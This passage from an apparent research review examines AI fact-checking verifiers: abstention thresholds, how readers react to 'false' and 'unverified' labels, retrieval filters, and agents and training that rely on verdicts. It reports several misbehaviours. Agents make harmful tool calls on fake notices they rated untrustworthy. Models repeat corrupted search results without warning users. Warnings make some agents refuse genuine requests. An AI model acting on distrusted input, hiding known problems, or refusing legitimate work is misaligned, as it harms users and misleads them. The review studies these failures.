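The models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, although following the rule would have meant abstaining more. Offering the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the middle threshold, a far larger effect than any change in the threshold had. An evaluator who tested only one threshold could easily mistake this increase for evidence that the models were following the rule.

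The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain the result. In another test, Moon gave each model a proposed answer and the probability that it was right, then asked whether to give that answer. The threshold still made little difference to the models' decisions, although some models also relied on their own view of the answer.

Larger models abstain more when told to require more confidence, but they don't follow the stated threshold accurately. Kumaran and colleagues found this increase in all four models they tested, although Gemma barely responded to the instruction until the researchers reworded it. A model that is 80% confident should answer at any threshold below 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. DeepSeek reached that point at about 76%, which is close to correct. According to Moon, four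 frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more at higher thresholds, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored better by never answering.

Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds, using examples at 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although a lower threshold should make it answer more. After training on four thresholds, its answer rate fell as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to a prompt with a 75% threshold made both versions answer more than 90% of questions. A builder is better off applying the threshold in code, after the model has produced a score. Coverage then can't rise as the threshold rises, and rewording the prompt can't disable the threshold.

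### Is the verdict right, and can the evidence settle the claim?

A single confidence score combines doubt about whether the evidence can settle the claim with doubt about whether the verifier has interpreted that evidence correctly.

Wagner found that the output probabilities of five models ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. The models were about as confident when answering an unanswerable question as when getting an answerable one wrong. A classifier trained on their internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

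Much of that success came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier given only the list of words in each question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore ran a harder test on real questions from Reddit, half of them based on a false assumption. Activations scored 0.69 to 0.78, output probabilities 0.49 to 0.58, and asking the model directly at most 0.67. When told to point out false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. Giving that instruction only when the activations indicated a problem lowered the rates to 42% and 14%.

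A rule with two cut-offs releases an answer only if the question seems answerable and the answer seems right. With Llama, this rule released 12 of 16 correct answers in the final test, compared with 5 for a cut-off on confidence alone. A single score combining both signals released 13, so two cut-offs may not be the best way to raise coverage. The counts are small, and the limits were lenient, allowing the model to release up to half of its wrong answers.

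Keeping the signals separate helps a fact-checker choose the right response. If the evidence can't settle the claim, the system should search again or wait. If the evidence is sufficient but the verdict is doubtful, a stronger model or a person should check it. But Wagner's classifier judged only questions. A version for verifiers would have to judge a claim together with its passages. It would also need training examples in which the passages come close to settling the claim, because Qiu and colleagues found that a verifier learns almost nothing about hard examples from easy ones.

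### When people can check only a fixed number a day

The earlier calculations for Elmsby assumed that a human would check every claim on which the verifier abstained. Suppose the platform receives 1,000 claims a day, the verifier abstains on 300, and the staff can check 100. The backlog grows by 200 claims a day and reaches 2,000 after ten days, which is 20 days' work. Staff who check the claims in order will reach most rumours after people have stopped sharing them.

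The platform could allow only 100 abstentions a day and give the other 200 claims firm verdicts. The cut-off had rejected those verdicts, so the 5% error limit would no longer apply, and the failure would be worst on busy news days. Alternatively, the platform could keep the cut-off and leave 200 claims marked "unverified" and unchecked. The error limit would still apply, but the penalty for abstaining on those claims would be the harm done by leaving the question open, rather than the price of a human check.

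Either way, someone has to decide which claims go to the staff. Sending the least certain claims first is not always best, because a more certain claim may reach far more people. Suppose an "unverified" label without a human check costs as much as two checks, and the earlier costs of 10 for a false positive and 4 for a missed falsehood still apply. For a claim with a 60% chance of being false, the verifier's lowest-cost label is "unverified", at a cost of 2. For a claim with a 30% chance, it is "true", at an expected cost of 1.2. If both claims have the same audience, a human check prevents more harm on the first. If ten times as many people will see the second, the staff should check that one first.

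Claims that nobody can settle yet should stay out of the queue. A checker who spends an hour on the arson claim that night will also end up with "unverified", so the system should set it aside and try again when the fire service reports.

The staff should also check some claims on which the verifier did not abstain. If they see only abstentions, they will not learn how often the firm verdicts are wrong. Checking ten randomly chosen firm verdicts a day would take a tenth of their capacity and produce a new sample of 400 in 40 days, enough to recalculate the bound using claims the platform actually receives.

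## How true, false and unverified labels change what readers believe

Elmsby's thresholds depend on guesses about how readers react to labels. Treating a false positive as ten times as bad as a human check is right only if readers who see "false" under the electrician's post stop believing it. An "unverified" label does little harm only if it leaves readers' beliefs roughly unchanged. Experiments can measure both reactions, but their results for "unverified" conflict.

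### Forty headlines and an early ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 people in the United States the same 40 political headlines, 20 true and 20 false, laid out like posts on a social network. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Both halves had four conditions:

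- a control group saw only the headlines
- a "forced" group saw ChatGPT's reply beneath every headline
- an "optional" group could click to see the reply
- a fourth group saw fact checks written by people

The replies came from a January 2023 version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, could not search the web and no longer exists. The researchers gave it each headline once and asked whether it was likely to be true. Participants read its answers as ordinary text, without a one-word label. Three of the researchers sorted the answers into "true", "unsure" and "false".

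| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | 4 (20%) |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

ChatGPT identified nearly all the false headlines but confirmed only three of the 40 headlines as true. Newer models with search do far better on true claims, so ChatGPT's mix of labels is out of date, but readers' reactions to the labels are still informative.

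The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a reader believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and six of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 30 points. Discernment was 4.5 points lower in the forced group than in the control group, but the 95% interval ran from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher, so there may have been no effect. The optional group differed from the control group by 0.3 points. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18.1 points.

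In the forced group, belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT rated them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when its answer was uncertain.

The 18-point gain is a poor measure of how much better people are than chatbots at persuading readers. The human fact checks were always right, opened with "The above claim is True" or "The above claim is False", and said whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers recruited the group that saw these checks a year after the others, at the request of reviewers. Nearly all the gain came from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true headlines, while belief in false headlines fell by only about 2.4 points.

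All these results describe unusually attentive readers. In the groups with usable records, 50% to 67% of participants failed an attention check, and the researchers excluded them.

### How the label mix produced the loss

The 4.5-point loss can be reconstructed from ChatGPT's labels by multiplying each change in belief by the share of headlines it applied to. The table's estimates come from DeVerna and colleagues' supplementary regression, which adjusts for age and education, so they differ slightly from the raw figures above.

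| Headline and answer | Share of the true or false headlines | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called false | 20% | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| True, unsure | 65% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called true | 15% | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| False, called false | 90% | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 10% | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −4.5 |

With the raw figures, false positives account for a loss of about 2.6 points and doubt about false headlines for about 0.9, or 3.5 points together. The table also shows that correct refutations did as much damage as false positives. Participants believed false headlines slightly more after reading that they were false. DeVerna and colleagues left this result out of their main findings because the raw data did not support it.

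This may be due to chance differences between the groups. If people in the forced group would have believed every headline 2.9 points more anyway, subtracting 2.9 from each change in belief corrects for that. The total stays at −4.5, because discernment is the difference between belief in true and false headlines, but the contribution of each kind of label changes. False positives then lower discernment by 3.0 points, doubt about true headlines by 1.1 and doubt about false headlines by 0.7, while correct refutations don't lower it. With or without this correction, the loss from false positives equals between half and two-thirds of the net loss.

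Discernment also weights true and false headlines equally, however many of each a reader sees. By the regression estimates, ChatGPT's answers lowered belief in true headlines by an average of 0.9 percentage points and raised belief in false ones by 3.6. Over 1,000 headlines, half of them false, a reader would believe about four or five fewer true headlines and 18 more false ones. If only 5% were false, the reader would believe about nine fewer true headlines and two more false ones. In an ordinary feed, where most headlines are true, a verifier biased towards "false" therefore does most of its harm by reducing belief in true claims.

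The sharing results show a similar pattern. Sharing discernment hardly changed in the forced group (−0.4 points), but the regression estimates imply that people became about five points more willing to share both true and false headlines. Chance differences between the groups could explain part of this. Still, a platform that tracked only discernment would not notice if its fact checks were increasing the spread of both.

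### Predicting the effect of other labels

If readers reacted to each kind of answer as they did in this experiment, we could use the same arithmetic to predict the effect of a verifier that gives those answers at different rates.

| Verifier | True headlines labelled true / unsure / false | False headlines labelled unsure / false | Predicted change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as tested | 15% / 65% / 20% | 10% / 90% | −4.5 |
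| The same, with "unsure" in place of each false positive | 15% / 85% / 0% | 10% / 90% | −1.9 |
| Always "false" | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | −14.9 |
| Always "unsure" | 0% / 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | −8.6 |
| Nearly always right | 85% / 10% / 5% | 5% / 95% | +0.4 |
| Always right | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% | +1.9 |

Abstaining instead of making false positives would have recovered 2.6 of the 4.5 points, which is a fair argument for an "unverified" label. But a verifier that labeled everything "unverified" would apparently do much more harm than one that showed no labels, although that prediction comes almost entirely from two false headlines.

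A perfect verifier would gain only 1.9 points, about a tenth of what the human fact checks achieved. Label bias therefore can't be the main reason ChatGPT helped so much less than the human fact checks did. Readers also responded weakly when ChatGPT was right.

None of these predictions deserves much confidence. The estimated effect of a false positive comes from four headlines, that of a correct confirmation from three, and that of doubt about a falsehood from two. Testing hundreds of people on two headlines gives a good estimate only for those two. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment could not measure the effect of a missed falsehood, which any real verifier will sometimes produce. The predictions are also based on the assumption that readers react to "unsure" in the same way whatever other labels they see. But readers may take "unsure" as a sign that a headline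 is false if they have just seen ten confirmed, or that it is true if they have just seen ten refuted.

The optional group provides even weaker evidence, because participants chose which of ChatGPT's replies to open. When ChatGPT correctly refuted a false headline, participants who opened the reply were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who left the reply closed. But they may well have opened the replies about headlines they already believed.

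### Newer chatbots and stronger reactions

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The chatbot could search the web and had to open its answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources. One version used left-leaning news outlets and a left-leaning persona, and the other used right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

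Each participant rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot, and rated it again. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
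| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version, the experiment and whether the headline was true. Participants mostly followed the labels, including the wrong ones. Labelling a true headline false reduced trust in it about as much as labelling it true increased trust. Other researchers call this loss of trust in accurate content the "tainted truth effect". When the chatbots failed to flag a false headline, readers' views shifted less, by a quarter to half a point.

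These results look far better than DeVerna's. More accurate labels matter a great deal, but they can't explain the whole difference, because by a rough estimate even ChatGPT's 2023 labels would have helped He's participants. If those participants had received verdicts in the proportions that ChatGPT gave in 2023, and had reacted to each kind of verdict as the table shows, the gap between their trust in true headlines and in false ones would still have widened by 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.9 in the second. If the verdicts had been right 90% of the time and wrong the other 10%, the gap would have widened by 1.4 and 1.6 points.

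The rest of the difference comes from how people reacted to the same verdict. When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, participants in He and colleagues' study trusted the headline less, whereas those in DeVerna's believed it slightly more. He and colleagues suggest three reasons: their chatbot was set up for fact-checking and could search, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could question the chatbot instead of reading a saved answer.

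Clearer verdicts may also have helped. Every first reply in He's experiments began with a verdict, while ChatGPT's answers in 2023 often discussed what was possible. But clarity alone is unlikely to be enough, because the human fact checks in DeVerna's experiment were just as clear and also barely reduced belief in false headlines.

The before-and-after comparison probably makes the newer chatbots look more effective than they are. He and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after a conversation, but had no control group that rated the headlines twice without one. People asked to rate a headline again after questioning a chatbot about it may feel that the researchers expect a new answer. DeVerna's separate control group largely avoids this problem. The two teams used different models, wording, headlines and comparisons, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference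 in results.

### Whose fact-checker it is

People also ask chatbots for fact checks during online arguments. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to two AI assistants, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The assistants agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

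For a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. For comparison, the professionals matched each other only 64.0% of the time. According to Rand, Grok 4 also reached 64% when the researchers used it through the developer API, so X users were getting worse answers than the technology could provide.

Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact checks from the assistants made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. This supports He's finding that readers respond to AI fact checks and suggests that DeVerna's null result came from an older system or an unusual design.

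The survey also found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact check when they knew it came from Grok. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. By contrast, He and colleagues found that the political distance between a reader and a chatbot hardly mattered, except when a true headline was itself far from the reader's politics. In that case, confirmation from a politically distant chatbot raised trust less. An experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) found that fact checks worked especially well on Republicans when an AI produced them.

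Reputation might explain why these findings differ. Participants knew the unbranded chatbots in He's study only by their behaviour and a list of news outlets, while Grok has an owner whose politics many readers know. Politics may also matter more when people choose a fact-checker than when they read its answer. In He's second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

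The same false positive can therefore do different amounts of harm depending on the name attached to it. The size of this effect on real platforms is largely unknown. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Asking Grok* that researchers have studied the accuracy of these assistants much more than how people use them in real conversations.

### What readers infer from a missing label

When a program that writes Community Notes abstains, the Elmsby arson claim appears without a note, perhaps just below a false post that carries a correction. Some readers will conclude that the arson claim has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this inference in *The Implied Truth Effect* and showed that it is reasonable.

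Their argument uses Bayes' rule, and a simplified version is enough here. Let q be the share of claims that are true, and let k be the share of false claims that receive a "false" label. Assume the labels are never wrong. The chance that an unlabelled claim is true is then

q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − k))

If half the claims are true, and labels appear on three-quarters of the false claims and none of the true ones, the chance that an unlabeled claim is true is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%, up from 50% without any labels. If only 5% of the false claims carry labels, the chance is 51%, so a missing label tells readers almost nothing about whether a claim is true.

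In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some of them saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), the participants who saw labels gave the labelled false headlines an average rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in a group that saw no labels. They rated both the unlabelled false headlines (0.229 compared with 0.220) and the true headlines (0.542 compared with 0.530) slightly higher than that group did. These effects are tiny, possibly because the label was easy to miss. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

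The second experiment put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people what they would share. Without stamps, participants said they would share 29.8% of the false headlines. Stamps cut this to 16.1% for the stamped headlines but raised it to 36.2% for the others. Overall, stamps reduced the sharing of false headlines by almost nine percentage points. If both effects stayed the same size, stamps would stop helping once they covered less than about a third of the false headlines. But the increase for unstamped headlines should shrink as stamps become rarer, because readers can then infer less from a missing stamp.

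A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. This made it clear that nobody had checked the headlines without a stamp. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, with people willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines. They were willing to share 46.0% of the verified true headlines, compared with 40.9% without stamps.

This result supports using a verifier that confirms true claims as well as refuting false ones. ChatGPT in 2023 would have been little help, since it confirmed only three of 40 headlines. The supply of human labels may also be shrinking. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, reported by Indicator, found that X users requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch than earlier trends predicted. With fewer notes, people who don't ask Grok for an answer see more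 posts that have no label.

### Attempts to reproduce the effect, and doubt that spreads to true stories

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) tested for the same effect in an experiment on 2,994 people. Participants in the main conditions saw six false headlines and three true ones. When four of the false headlines were labelled, belief in the other two was higher by 0.02 points on a four-point accuracy scale if the labels read "Disputed", and by 0.04 if they read "Rated false". The experiment was too small to distinguish these differences from zero, but they are close to the 0.03 that Pennycook's team had found, so the result is not a failure to replicate.

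Clayton's experiment did find a different side effect. Some participants first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. A warning that doesn't identify the false stories can lead readers to doubt all of them. Among participants who also saw "Rated false" on particular headlines, the loss of belief in true headlines disappeared, perhaps because the labels showed them which headlines to doubt. The test included only three true headlines, so this evidence is tentative.

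Labeling specific claims as false makes other claims look slightly more credible, while vague warnings make all claims look slightly less credible. An "unverified" label resembles both, because it is attached to one claim but doesn't indicate whether that claim is true or false.

### How readers take "unverified"

In principle, an "unverified" label should prevent the implied truth effect on the claims that carry it, because readers can no longer assume that those claims passed a check. It would not prevent the effect on claims that the system never examined. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the label itself changes how much readers believe a claim.

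| Experiment | What readers saw | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | A paragraph expressing uncertainty | Belief up 1.2 points | Belief up 9.8 points |
| He and colleagues, first experiment | "Unverifiable", with reasons and sources | Trust down 0.63 | Trust down 0.49 |
| He and colleagues, second experiment | The same | Trust up 0.19 | Trust down 0.66 |

Only DeVerna's experiment compares an expression of doubt with no fact check. The study by He and colleagues instead compared before-and-after ratings, and its results for "unverifiable" were not always statistically significant.

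The wording of the 2023 answers could explain much of the contrast. ChatGPT often wrote "It is possible that", repeated the headline, and then added that it had no information on whether the event had happened. A reader in a hurry may remember only the first half of such an answer, whereas an answer that opens with "Unverifiable" states the doubt first.

The mix of labels may also explain the effect for some readers, though it doesn't fit the whole pattern. ChatGPT labeled almost every false headline "false", and 13 of the 15 headlines it labeled "unsure" were true, so an "unsure" label happened to be good evidence that a headline was true. Participants who noticed how often it said "false" could reasonably have taken "unsure" as a mild endorsement. But then belief in the true headlines should have risen as well, and it rose by only 1.2 points.

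Readers can take the label "Lack of Evidence" to mean that a claim is false. Park, Park and colleagues (2021) found this in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, which examined whether people see "Mixed Evidence", "Divided Evidence" and "Lack of Evidence" as neutral. *An Experimental Study to Understand User Experience and Perception Bias* (2021) reports the same result from 66,870 decisions, in which people gave their view of an unproven claim before and after seeing a hypothetical fact check. "Lack of Evidence" had much the same effect as "false", but the other borderline labels did not. The paper attributes this to a dislike of uncertainty.

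That reaction has some basis, since most of the claims that fact-checkers write about are false, and missing evidence can itself count against a claim. But readers can't tell from a two- or three-word label whether the missing evidence counts against this particular claim.

Labelling a false claim "disputed" can reduce belief in it almost as much as labelling it false. In Clayton's experiment, 29% of participants without a general warning accepted an unlabelled false headline as at least somewhat accurate. The label "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" lowered this to 19%, and "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" lowered it to 16%, so the "disputed" label had about three-quarters of the effect of the "false" one. This is useful when the claim is false, but a platform that printed "disputed" whenever its verifier abstained might do nearly as much damage to the Elmsby electrician as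 a false positive would.

The wording of the label therefore affects who is harmed when a fact-checking system abstains. If readers take "unverified" to mean "probably false", it harms people who posted something true, and if they take it to mean "possible", it harms the teenager accused in the arson rumour. In either case, a platform that assumes the label is neutral when setting its thresholds will set them wrongly.

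Someone building a fact-checker could try naming the missing fact instead of grading the claim. "No evidence of arson" resembles the label that readers took as false, and "It is possible that arsonists set the fire" resembles ChatGPT's answers. "The fire service has not yet said what caused the fire" resembles neither, and readers would know what to wait for. An experiment could easily test whether this wording leaves belief unchanged. It would show different readers the same claims with each of these wordings, with a bare "unverified" and with no label, and it would need many more than two false claims on which the verifier abstained.

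## What happens when other software acts on the labels

A reader can leave an "unverified" claim undecided, but a program usually has to keep a passage or drop it, make a payment or refuse it, or reward an answer or withhold the reward. Whoever writes the program must decide which action "unverified" leads to, and the program then treats the label as either "true" or "false". The same verifier can do well or badly depending on that choice.

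### A filter on retrieved passages

Many chatbots search for passages before they answer a question, and a builder can put a verifier between the search and the answer to keep false passages out. Suppose a search returns 80 true passages and 20 false ones, and the builder tries both a cautious verifier and a committed one.

| Verifier | 80 true passages labelled true / unverified / false | 20 false passages labelled true / unverified / false |
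|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 / 38 / 2 | 1 / 9 / 10 |
| Committed | 70 / 4 / 6 | 6 / 2 / 12 |

The next table shows what reaches the chatbot under each rule.

| Verifier and rule | True passages kept | False passages kept | False share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, "unverified" let through | 78 | 10 | 11% |
| Committed, "unverified" let through | 74 | 8 | 10% |
| Cautious, "unverified" blocked | 40 | 1 | 2% |
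| Committed, "unverified" blocked | 70 | 6 | 8% |

Letting passages labeled "unverified" through makes the two verifiers almost equal. Blocking them makes the cautious verifier's output much cleaner but also removes half the true passages. The choice makes little difference for the committed verifier, which labels only six passages "unverified".

The two verifiers have similar ability, with sensitivity between 1.6 and 2.0 at either cut-off, but the gap between the upper and lower criteria is 1.8 for the cautious verifier and 0.3 for the committed one.

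Losing true passages does the most harm when there are few of them. If a question has only two true passages, and the filter's errors on them are independent, the cautious verifier blocks both a quarter of the time and the committed verifier does so less than 2% of the time. When a verifier's prompt makes it abstain, the filter therefore blocks more true passages.

The choice of rule also matters more as misinformation becomes more common. If half the passages were false, the content left by the cautious verifier would be 34% false if "unverified" passages were let through and 9% false if they were blocked. For the committed verifier, the figures would be 30% and 26%. *ReliableRAG* (2026) reports that simply excluding low-credibility documents worked much worse as the share of misinformation rose. Its method evaluates individual facts, so it can keep a correct fact from a low-credibility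 document.

In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that uses both rules. It compares sentences from different passages and removes those that conflict with better-supported ones. Under its scoring formula, a sentence that nothing supports or contradicts would normally stay and reach the chatbot in a list of "verified claims", so the filter treats individual unverified sentences as true. But if too many contradictions remain, or the surviving sentences come from too few websites, the filter blocks everything and the chatbot answers from memory.

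With errors planted in half the passages, the filter raised GPT-4o-mini's factuality score from 54% to 83%. With errors in all of them, the model scored 40% using the passages, 76% from memory and 78% with the filter. Blocking worked well because the model could already answer most of the questions from memory. On the night of the Elmsby fire, a chatbot could not answer questions about it that way. The filter also relies on false passages contradicting each other, but ten websites repeating the same rumour would agree.

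Hardly any studies have directly tested how a fact-checking verifier's label bias changes a later system's resistance to misinformation, though two come close. A direct test would keep the claims and the later system fixed, vary the verifier's thresholds, and count the false statements in the final answers.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) examined a system that labels documents by the side they take and balances them, to counter search results stacked with one-sided material. At least one of the five documents supplied was mislabelled for 30.5% of questions in one test collection and 23.3% in the other. With the full defence, the remaining bias was small (between −0.050 and +0.082) whether or not a label was wrong. This is reassuring about occasional errors, but the labels recorded which side a document took, not whether it was accurate, and the comparison did not separate errors favouring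 one label from errors favouring the other.

The other study is Bakke and Heggelund's experiment with imaginary fact-checking articles. Slanting the articles substantially changed which real documents the search returned but barely changed the final verdicts. A slant can therefore affect the evidence without showing up in the verdict. Articles written from an objective perspective returned documents more like those found with refuting articles than with supporting ones. Because the slant entered before the search, the experiment doesn't show how biased verdicts would affect a program that uses them.

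### Sending the label along with the passage

Instead of choosing a rule, a builder could pass everything on with its label and let the next model use the label as an input. This helps only if the label affects that model's output.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Six models repeated the wrong answer 75.4% of the time when the results had no reliability label, 74.9% when the label was "High" and 70.3% when it was "Low", although the prompt included an instruction to consider the labels. If labels had the same small effect on the cautious verifier's nine unverified false passages, they would help about as much as blocking fewer than one of those passages.

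A model with no better source might be right to report a doubtful result if it also warns that the result is doubtful. In their main experiment, with 14 models, Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a corrupted search result or calculation. The models had often detected the problem. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning for 88% and 96% of the wrong calculations they passed on.

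Small models also respond to hints from plainly unreliable sources. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added lines such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to questions with four options. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average, enough to increase a probability of 25% to about 71%. A hint attributed to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised the log-odds by 0.44 on average, enough to increase a probability of 25% to 34%.

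Guo and colleagues also told the models how often a source was right. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should shift the log-odds by

log(3r / (1 − r))

The correct shift towards a hint is zero when the source is 25% accurate, which is the level of guessing, and negative below that. Both models moved towards the hint even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Warnings attached to retrieved text reduced the effect of the hints but did not eliminate it.

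A direct denial worked much better. When a professor's hint said that the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A system that has refuted a passage may therefore do better to pass on the correction than a low reliability grade. It can't do this for a passage it labels "unverified", because it has no correction to pass on.

### Agents that act on notices they distrust

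An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send messages or make payments. How an agent should treat an "unverified" label depends on the action it might take. Suppose software in Elmsby can respond to the electrician's post by booking a wiring inspection. Booking the inspection does 1 unit of harm and missing a real fault does 20, so booking makes sense if the post has more than a 5% chance of being true. The software can also respond to the arson post by suspending the accused teenager's library card. That does 10 units of harm if the accusation is false and 1 unit of good if it is true, so suspending the card makes sense only if the accusation has more than about a 91% chance of being true.

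Under Elmsby's thresholds, "unverified" covers claims with a 10% to 75% chance of being true. Every claim in that range justifies the inspection but not the suspension, so the builder needs a separate rule for each action.

But a rule has no effect if the agent doesn't follow its own judgement. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 fake notices. Some asked for passwords or payments, and others announced changes to schedules, places or procedures. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked it to act on the notice using simulated tools. The table shows how often the models made the harmful tool call.

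| Model | All false notices | Notices it had rated 3 or lower | All, without the rating step | All, with a warning about misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 98% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 91% | 79% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 97% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% | 7% |

The models acted on notices they rated as untrustworthy almost as often as on false notices in general. Rewriting the notices to look more like scams lowered the average rating by about one point but reduced the rate of harmful calls by only 4.8 percentage points.

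The user's request had a stronger effect. When the user merely forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful calls on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. A model might reasonably treat a direct request as the user's decision, but it should then at least object before acting. Kanaan and colleagues did not record whether the models warned the user when they acted.

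Asking for a rating reduced harmful calls by 15 points on average, so a test that always asks for one will make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use. Reminding a model of its own rating just before it acted cut harmful calls by 16 points on average, about as much as the general warning did.

The warning also stopped some legitimate actions. With it, Gemini carried out 48% of the requests based on genuine notices, down from 89% without it. Llama's rate fell from 96% to 78%. Many of the false notices concerned schedules or places at fictional organisations, which a model can't check by reading the notice. The useful response in those cases is to look for confirmation elsewhere, but the test measured only whether the models acted.

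Training gave stronger but uneven protection. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and the smaller Gemma model to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested them on real scams and false claims. Llama made harmful calls on 27% of these attacks and Gemma on 16%, compared with 97% and 99% for versions trained only on genuine notices. Without the rating step, the rates for the models trained to refuse false notices were 71% and 44%.

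In all these tests, the acting model produced the rating itself. A label from a separate verifier might affect the model's actions more or less than its own rating does. Builders can enforce the label in code by blocking any irreversible action unless the verdict is "true".

### One misinformed agent among several

Some systems have several agents discuss a question before answering. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three agents. None tried to deceive the others, but some had read a false passage. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number misinformed.

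With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, whereas in a vote they would have outnumbered it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than the vote. These experiments used passages that two other models had confirmed were misleading, so ordinary false passages would probably reduce accuracy less.

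Becker and colleagues then added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the agents voted. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 and 8 points for two of the three models. Becker and colleagues suggest that the list came too late, after the agents had stated their answers.

Warning the agents in one sentence that the extra information might be unreliable worked better. It raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents were misinformed, with no significant loss when the passage was true. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the verifier was tested only in groups with one misinformed agent. In those groups, the other two agents usually outvoted the misinformed one, and the warning helped in only some cases, by 6 to 10 points. Still, a builder who adds a verifier to such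 a group should probably run it before the discussion starts.

### Verdicts as rewards in training

When a verifier supplies the rewards in reinforcement learning, the model can learn the verifier's mistakes. The experiments so far mostly use verifiers that check sums, programs and other problems with definite answers, not news claims, so they can only suggest how a biased fact-checker would affect a model trained on its rewards.

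Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. (These studies use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which this report calls a missed falsehood.) Random errors mostly slow learning. In theory, they reduce the training signal by a fraction equal to the share of wrong answers accepted plus the share of right answers rejected. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones leaves 60% of the signal, and so does one with the two rates swapped.

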